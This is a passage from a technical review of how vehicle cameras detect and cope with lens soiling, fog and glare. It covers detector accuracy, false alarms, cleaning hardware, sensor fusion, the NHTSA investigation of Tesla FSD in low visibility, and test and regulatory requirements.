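| Opacity | 0.70 |
| Opacity and position | 0.72 |
| Opacity, position and worst tiles | 0.72 |
| The same, with adjusted weights | 0.79 |

Opacity accounts for most of the improvement. Position adds so little that its effect could be chance, and giving more weight to the image centre may be wrong for a parking camera, though the weights can be changed. The final 0.79 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper presents the adjustment of the weights as a response to results on the same truck images. The 0.72 from the original weights is a safer estimate.

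The scores on WoodScape itself are much higher, with a correlation of 0.99, but they are less reliable. The split has 4,000 images for training and validation and 1,000 for testing, the same sizes as the public folders, which have leakage between training and test images. The paper does not mention regrouping the frames.

Adding training images generated by a diffusion model made this detector worse. The correlation on the truck images fell from 0.79 to 0.77 with 989 generated images and to 0.71 with 1,260. Some areas labeled "transparent" contained dirt that looked opaque. Uřičář and colleagues gained almost 18 points from GAN images, but their detector only found soiling and did not grade it.

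### Steady readings over time

Estimates from single frames jump about as the background changes, even when the dirt does not. The framework smooths them with a moving average:

new reading = (1 − α) × previous reading + α × current estimate

A small network chooses α for each frame, between 0.05 and 0.40. Smoothing cut the typical fluctuation by 51.5% and barely changed the correlation with the severity labels, which fell from 0.788 to 0.783. But α stayed close to 0.25 throughout, and a fixed value of 0.25 reduced the fluctuation just as much, so the network was unnecessary on these mostly unchanging sequences.

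Smoothing delays the response to a sudden splash. If the severity jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and α is 0.25, the reading is 0.3 after one frame and passes 0.7 after five. At 30 frames per second, five frames take 0.17 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 5 m in that time. If the detector ran only once a second to save computation, the same five readings would take five seconds, and the car would travel almost 140 m. According to the paper, its filter may lag behind sudden changes. Its tests do not include splashes, ice or the moment of cleaning.

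### Detecting degradation without naming the cause

A soiling detector may miss a kind of dirt absent from its training data. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker and colleagues instead measure how far an image departs from clean ones, whatever the cause.

They add a small branch to an object detector and train it with pairs of different photographs that have undergone the same sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression. The branch turns each image into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar within a pair and different between pairs. Since the two photographs show different things, the only way to do this is to represent the degradation and ignore the scene. The average list for clean photographs then serves as a reference:

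warning value = 1 − cosine of the angle between the image's list and the reference

An image whose vector points in the same direction as the reference vector scores 0, and one whose vector is at 60° to the reference scores 0.5. Developers set the alarm threshold using clean images, and may have to change it for a different camera.

On everyday photographs with synthetic degradation, a random degraded image had a higher warning value than a random clean one in 89% of cases at the mildest level and 97% at the strongest. Using the detector's own confidence instead gave only 53% to 78%. Confidence is a poor warning signal partly because it is available only for detected objects. If fog hides every car, the detector outputs no low-confidence boxes, and the result looks like an empty road.

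The method is weak on light soiling. It was tested with a spatter filter, which imitates splashes on the lens. The score was 55% at the mildest level, hardly better than guessing, but rose to 87% at the third level and almost 100% at the fourth. The method is also weak on real weather. Adding synthetic weather to the training raised the score for heavy rain from 79% to 87% on one dataset, but for heavy snow only from 69% to 72%.

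The extra branch takes 0.67 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Its warning applies to the whole image and does not distinguish mud from fog, so it cannot direct a cleaning system. The warning also doesn't predict whether the detector will fail. Across 120 combinations of degradation and severity, those that were easier to recognise generally harmed detection more (a Spearman correlation of 0.85), but the detector can still find an unusual-looking image easy or make a mistake on one that looks normal.

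### Missed soiling and false alarms

Every detector has a threshold above which it reports soiling. Lowering it catches more dirt but also produces more false alarms. Networks differ in the same way, as these tile results show:

| Network | Clean tiles reported as soiled | Soiled tiles reported as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Net-4 (*SoildNet* without channel reordering) | 0.8% | 18.6% |
| *SoildNet* | 4.4% | 6.2% |
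| *TiledSoilingNet* | 9.0% | 0.8% |

The last row comes from a different dataset, so the table does not show which network is best. Das deliberately favoured the clean class, using 70,000 completely clean images in a dataset of 144,053, because needless washing empties the washer tank. *SoilingNet* instead erred towards reporting soiling at tile level. It detected about 99% of soiled tiles, but between 29% and 41% of the tiles it reported as soiled were clean.

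False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than in these tests because real lenses are usually clean. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of clean images, Becker's method missed 26% of the mildest synthetic degradations and 9% of the strongest. If 100 of 10,000 images were degraded, at those rates it would find 74 to 91 of them but also raise 495 false alarms on the 9,900 clean images, so about six out of seven alarms would be false.

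Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but not as much as a simple calculation suggests. If false alarms were independent and each had a 5% probability, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. In practice, one lasting cause can trigger several in a row. Das and colleagues found that clouds and sun glare are often mistaken for opaque soiling, and a bank of cloud can stay in view for minutes. Uřičář and colleagues found that motion blur at high speed is mistaken for transparent soiling.

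The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the lens is dirty, acting makes sense when:

p × cost of missing the dirt > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If leaving dirt on the lens a little longer is four times as bad as an unnecessary wash, the system should wash when p, the detector's estimated probability of soiling, exceeds 1/5. The perception software should lower its confidence in a part of the image once p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, if relying on that part when it is blocked is 100 times as bad as being needlessly cautious. One detector can serve both purposes if it outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, and if that probability is accurate for real driving, where soiling is much rarer than in the training images.

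A short test without false alarms is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a monitor for surveillance cameras on 9.09 hours of video and recorded no false alarms. The monitor detected 67% of the covered-lens events it was designed for but only 2% of other kinds of event. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero false alarms in nine hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one every three hours. For a car driven an hour a day, that rate would mean a needless wash or warning about twice a week.

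## What vehicles do when cameras are degraded, and what crashes and official tests show

Once a vehicle detects that a camera is degraded, it can clean the lens, rely on other sensors, slow down, warn the driver or stop. The right response depends on the cause. Washing the lens removes mud but doesn't help with fog, while slowing down helps with either because a slower car doesn't need to see as far ahead. The response also depends on whether the car has a driver, since a driverless taxi has nobody to hand control to.

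### Washing and heating the lens

A water jet can rinse mud off a camera, but it leaves drops behind. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, 1 millilitre of sprayed water left drops on about half of the glass, so a washed lens may also need a wiper, a puff of air or time to dry.

Heating prevents condensation and melts frost. Glass warmer than the dew point, the temperature at which vapour in the air condenses, doesn't mist over. Melting frost takes longer than its thickness suggests, because the glass has to warm up too. For example, a glass camera cover 5 cm² in area and 2 mm thick might carry 0.1 mm of ice at −10 °C. Warming and melting the ice takes about 16 joules, and warming the glass to 0 °C takes another 21. A 2-watt heater would need almost 20 seconds. It would take longer on a moving car, because the airflow carries heat away, so it makes sense to heat the cover before the car sets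 off.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating elements. The company says the system keeps sensors across its fleet clear of mud, slush and ice, so that cars can continue their trips without pulling over. Waymo supports this claim by describing its methods, but gives no failure rates.

Tesla leaves more of the cleaning to the owner, as its advice for the Cybertruck shows. The wipers clear the glass in front of the windscreen cameras but don't reach the cameras on the fenders or above the rear licence plate.

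### A lens that blurs out nearby dirt

Another approach is to leave the dirt in place and use a lens that blurs it until it barely shows in the image. Yoon, Kang and colleagues built such a lens, described in *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (2026). It is a metalens, a flat lens covered with structures smaller than a wavelength of light. It keeps objects beyond half a metre sharp and strongly blurs anything on a cover about 4.5 cm away.

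The difficulty is that a metalens focuses each colour differently. If it focuses distant objects in blue light of 450 nanometres, it also focuses nearby dirt, but in light of a longer wavelength:

wavelength for the dirt = 450 × (1 + focal length / distance to the dirt)

With a focal length of 4 mm and dirt 45 mm away, the result is 490 nanometres. A metalens that makes distant objects sharp in every colour therefore makes the dirt sharp as well. Yoon and colleagues added a filter that passes separate bands of red, green and blue and blocks the wavelengths between them. They then optimised the lens by computer so that distant objects come into focus in the bands that pass, while the dirt comes into focus mostly in the blocked wavelengths. A neural network removes the faint traces of dirt that remain.

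With obstructions in place, a segmentation network reached 67.0% mIoU on Cityscapes scenes recorded through this lens, compared with 46.7% and 46.0% through two other metalenses. The network had no extra training on such images.

A comparison with an ordinary camera lens would be more relevant to cars, because glass lenses bring all colours to nearly the same focus and already blur dirt close to the aperture. The new lens also makes noticeable errors on a clean view, where its PSNR is 23.4 dB, a typical error of 17 brightness levels. Its aperture is 2.5 mm wide, so a lump of mud 3 mm across can still block all the light for some pixels. Yoon and colleagues mainly have drones, mobile robots and medical endoscopes in mind, which are hard to clean and have little room for a larger lens.

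### What radar and lidar add

Radar is a better backup for cameras in fog than lidar. Automotive radar typically works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than that and hardly disturb the signal. Lidar uses near-infrared light with a wavelength of around 1 micrometre, which fog scatters about as strongly as visible light, so lidar loses range in dense fog, as cameras do. But because lidar supplies its own light, darkness doesn't affect it, and a low sun affects it less than it affects a camera.

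Radar is a limited backup for cameras. It measures distance and speed well but captures shape only coarsely, and it can't detect the words on a sign or the color of a traffic light. A car that has lost its cameras can use radar to avoid the vehicle in front, which is enough to slow down and pull over, but not to finish an ordinary city trip.

How much a second sensor helps also depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera misses 20 of 1,000 stopped cars in fog, a radar misses 50, and the misses are independent. About one car would then be missed by both sensors (0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000). If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it fails to brake only for that car, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, false alarms almost disappear, but it fails to brake for about 69 cars, compared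 with 20 using the camera alone.

Assuming that sensors fail independently is reasonable for a camera and a radar, which fail for different physical reasons, but it would be a poor assumption for two forward cameras, because the same fog or low sun degrades both.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras alone. It removed radar from its new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that contradictory sensor readings confuse the system, and that this is more dangerous than depending on one kind of sensor. This account comes from 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a Chinese motoring column that an AI wrote from public information, so some details may be unreliable. According to the column, Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and installed it in some Model S and Model X cars, but gave it up because it lowered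 the system's signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla instead uses the large amount of driving data from its fleet to improve the software.

The argument about conflict between sensors has some merit. A radar that often reports a bridge or a drinks can as an obstacle would either cause needless braking or force the designers to ignore it much of the time. But the argument applies to a particular radar and a particular way of combining sensors, and it weakens as either improves. It also has little relevance to dense fog, where the cameras provide no useful information that could conflict with the radar's.

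Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar because their strengths complement each other in bad weather. Most large Chinese carmakers also use several kinds of sensor, with lidar as a safety backup, according to 试驾备忘录. The price of a lidar has fallen to the order of a thousand yuan, and cars costing about 100,000 yuan now have one, so cost is a weaker objection to lidar than it was. The news site Electrek reports that Tesla's own engineers had advised keeping radar because conditions around the car could interfere with a camera-only system.

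Crash records can't currently settle the dispute, because Waymo's taxis and Tesla's cars differ in their software, mapping, cleaning systems and permitted areas as well as in their sensors, and Tesla's have a human driver who can intervene. A fair test would be to drive the same car through the same fog with its radar on and then off. Tesla is well placed to do this because many of its older cars were built with radar.

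### Slowing down

A vehicle can stop in time for a stationary obstacle only if it detects the obstacle from far enough away:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The delay is the time before the brakes act, and braking is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The table gives the highest speed at which a car can still stop, with a delay of half a second and typical values for braking:

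| Distance at which the car detects the obstacle | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Snow (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 101 km/h | 84 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |

Halving the detection distance lowers the safe speed by about a third, but bad weather often reduces grip as well. A car that detects obstacles at 80 m on a dry road but only at 40 m in falling snow should slow from about 100 to about 40 km/h.

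Waymo says that its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that its cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction. Each car also shares its weather readings with the rest of the fleet in the city. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra, far less than the more than 100 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver. It supplements its snow driving with closed tracks and simulation, where it prepares for rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

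试驾备忘录 reports that in November 2026, with version 15, Tesla changed how its driver-assistance system, FSD, controls speed in bad weather. The evidence that the change works is owners' accounts of driving in fog.

Adjusting speed in this way requires an accurate estimate of the camera's current detection distance. If fog has cut that distance to 40 m and the software is still set to 80 m, the car keeps driving at 100 km/h and hits the obstacle at high speed. Failing to detect the degradation is in one respect worse than missing a single object, because it affects the car's response to every obstacle until the fog clears.

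### Warning the driver or stopping

A driver needs more warning than a computer. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 42 m during the reaction and 64 m while braking, or 106 m in all. The warning therefore has to come almost four seconds before the car would hit the vehicle without braking, and a driver who has stopped paying attention needs even more time.

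In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a vehicle 106 m away keeps only about 4% of its contrast. A system can't give a useful warning if it waits until it has failed to recognise that vehicle or recognised it late, so it has to respond to the fog itself. In glare, it has to respond to the washed-out part of the image, even without evidence that an object is there.

Early warnings risk false alarms, and drivers tend to ignore an alarm that sounds at every patch of mist. A gentler alarm is easier to miss. In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert gentler by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

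A driverless vehicle has to reach a safe place by itself. Stopping in the lane is simple but dangerous in fog, because drivers behind may see the vehicle too late. Pulling over requires enough working sensors to find the edge of the road. It is often safest to decide before the trip whether conditions are good enough to drive. Waymo says it sets guidelines for when its vehicles operate, based on local conditions.

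### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Since 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated how FSD behaves in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened preliminary evaluation PE24031, lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

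On 18 March 2026 the agency closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, mainly because the later figure includes newer model years.

In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026, it was a failure of the degradation detection system to detect when the cameras were degraded and warn the driver, and the investigation now centres on that detection. Tesla had introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar.

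NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier warning might still have come too late to prevent them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. A second NHTSA document with the same title, which opened EA26002,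 extends the agency's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles show how the system can fail, but they aren't enough to calculate how often it does. Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing such crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported. The number of miles driven with FSD in fog or glare is also unknown. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a crash rate for bad weather would also require mileage by visibility.

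### Glare and dust in the air, not dirt on the lens

NHTSA names glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog and dust, but not lens soiling. In its information request of 2 July 2026, it defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". NHTSA explains in a footnote that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may overcome darkness. By that definition, mud that a washer can remove doesn't count as reduced visibility.

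The nine crashes are therefore relevant to soiling only because in both situations a car must be able to recognise from a poor image that the image is poor. They are not evidence that dirty lenses cause accidents.

Dirt may still have contributed to the crashes with glare, because dust on the glass worsens glare from a low sun. The public documents don't record how clean the glass was. NHTSA does ask about the improved camera cleaning and handling of occlusions that Tesla announced in December 2024 with FSD version 13.2.1.

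Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture, it could preserve detail in very bright areas that ordinary processing discards. It could not recover detail from pixels that the sun has driven to their maximum value, or remove the noise that scattered light adds. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

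### What the regulator asked for, and where the case stands

The letter of July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, several of them for the kind of measurements that perception researchers publish. NHTSA asks how far away FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between the first appearance of an obscuring condition, its recognition, the alert and the system's disengagement. For two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requests the number of training and test images with fog, glare and dust, and the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

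Those counts would show where Tesla set its threshold. The agency also wants details of every change made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. A carmaker pressed by customers who dislike sudden braking has a reason to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold does harm only in the rare cases where the obstacle is real.

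NHTSA also asks for the emails, test records and technical reports behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

The regulator also asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements is accurate. They include a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Such statements matter to the investigation because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road when fog appears.

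Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the design of the alerts. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can pursue a recall, as Just Auto points out, but it doesn't have to lead to one. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

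### Whole cars in artificial rain and fog

Tests of complete vehicles include everything between the lens and the brakes. A well-known one dates from 2021, when the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver-assistance systems with simulated rain. It worked with the research centre of the Automobile Club of Southern California, according to CarPro, and used a pump and nozzle to spray water onto the windscreen in front of the camera. AAA's *Rained Out* gives these results for simulated moderate to heavy rain:

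| System and situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking, stopped car ahead, 25 mph (40 km/h) | Collision in 17% of runs |
| Automatic emergency braking, stopped car ahead, 35 mph (56 km/h) | Collision in 33% of runs |
| Lane keeping assistance | Car left its lane in 69% of runs |

The higher speed roughly doubled the share of collisions. When braking at 6 m/s², it also doubles the braking distance, from about 10 m to about 20 m, so the car has to recognise the target from further away through the same wet glass.

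AAA's spray works as a perturbation test on a whole car because it adds water without changing the target or the road. But it reproduces only part of a rainstorm, since it wets the windshield without putting rain in front of the target or reflections on the road. A radar behind the grille stays dry, so cars that combine radar with a camera may do better in this test than in real rain. The 69% for lane keeping should also be compared with dry runs of the same cars, because these systems sometimes cross the lines in good weather too.

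AAA also tested a windscreen stamped with a pattern of insects, dirt and water, and noted minor differences but no loss of performance. This fits with a speck on a windscreen covering only a small angle of the camera's view, but it doesn't show that mud is harmless on an exposed fisheye lens. The cars and their software are now several years old, so the AAA figures are mostly of historical interest.

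In a newer test, ADAC, the German automobile club, drove several new cars through heavy rain and dense fog in a weather hall. The hall can repeat the same conditions for every car, with water or fog in the air as well as on the glass. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* describes how each car approached a stationary dummy vehicle with working brake lights, and a dummy pedestrian crossing the road, at a constant 30 km/h. Dense fog was the harder condition. Many cars failed to detect the pedestrian or the vehicle reliably in every run, and some could only reduce the force of the collision. The Mercedes CLA was the exception, performing well even in dense fog and darkness.

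The failures are striking at such a low speed. A car at 30 km/h needs about 10 m to stop, including a delay of half a second. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, an object 10 m away would keep 55% of its contrast, which most detectors should handle. Either the fog in the hall was much denser than that, or the braking systems need a much clearer view to activate. The published account doesn't give the visibility in metres, which would settle the question. The account comes from the company that supplied the dummies, which has an interest in such tests but less interest in which car does best.

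The CLA's result shows that emergency braking in dense fog is possible with equipment already on sale. The reason could be the sensors, the software or the threshold for braking, but the result doesn't show which. A handful of runs is also too few to establish reliability. If a car stops in five runs out of five, its true collision rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

ADAC's test also highlighted how the cars respond when a sensor is restricted, since a clear warning can help the driver. A car that brakes poorly in fog but warns the driver early may be safer than one that brakes slightly better but gives no warning.

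### What rules and test programmes require

Carmakers in Europe and many other countries need official approval to sell an automated system, and United Nations regulations set the conditions. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on certain roads without constant supervision. It requires the vehicle to have strategies to detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate for them. The vehicle may slow down, return control to the driver or prevent the system from being switched on. The manufacturer describes these strategies, and the approval authority assesses them.

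UN Regulation 171 applies to assistance systems in which the driver remains responsible, such as FSD (Supervised). It puts more weight on keeping drivers engaged and telling them when the system reaches its limits, both of which NHTSA is also examining. The United States doesn't use this approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can step in afterwards if it suspects a defect, so the American evidence comes from crash investigations.

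ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera behind a film of mud can work as designed and still produce an image in which the software misses a cyclist. The standard describes a process for finding such triggering conditions and gathering evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

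None of these three documents appears to prescribe a test with synthetic soiling. A manufacturer could include one in its evidence, but could also use track tests, road recordings or a combination.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards safety stars to new cars, has no legal force but strongly influences what carmakers build. Its 2026 requirements are divided among several protocols, of which *Assisted Driving* (Euro NCAP, 2026) covers assistance on motorways and rural roads. The protocol for frontal collisions (Euro NCAP, 2026) combines performance predictions with verification tests, and an appendix lists which "robustness layers" apply to which scenarios. Robustness here means that a system should keep working when circumstances differ from the standard test. These layers don't necessarily cover soiling, although a dirty or wet camera would fit the scheme.

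To be useful for approval under a rule like Regulation 157, which is concerned with detection range, a synthetic soiling test would need to report that range instead of the usual mIoU or mAP. If an authority knows that a stated amount of mud cuts the distance at which a car detects a pedestrian from 80 m to 40 m, it can judge whether the car may still drive at 60 km/h, which it can't do from a 20-point loss of mIoU. Simulated scenes contain the exact distance of every object, so researchers could calculate detection range from many of the experiments they already run.
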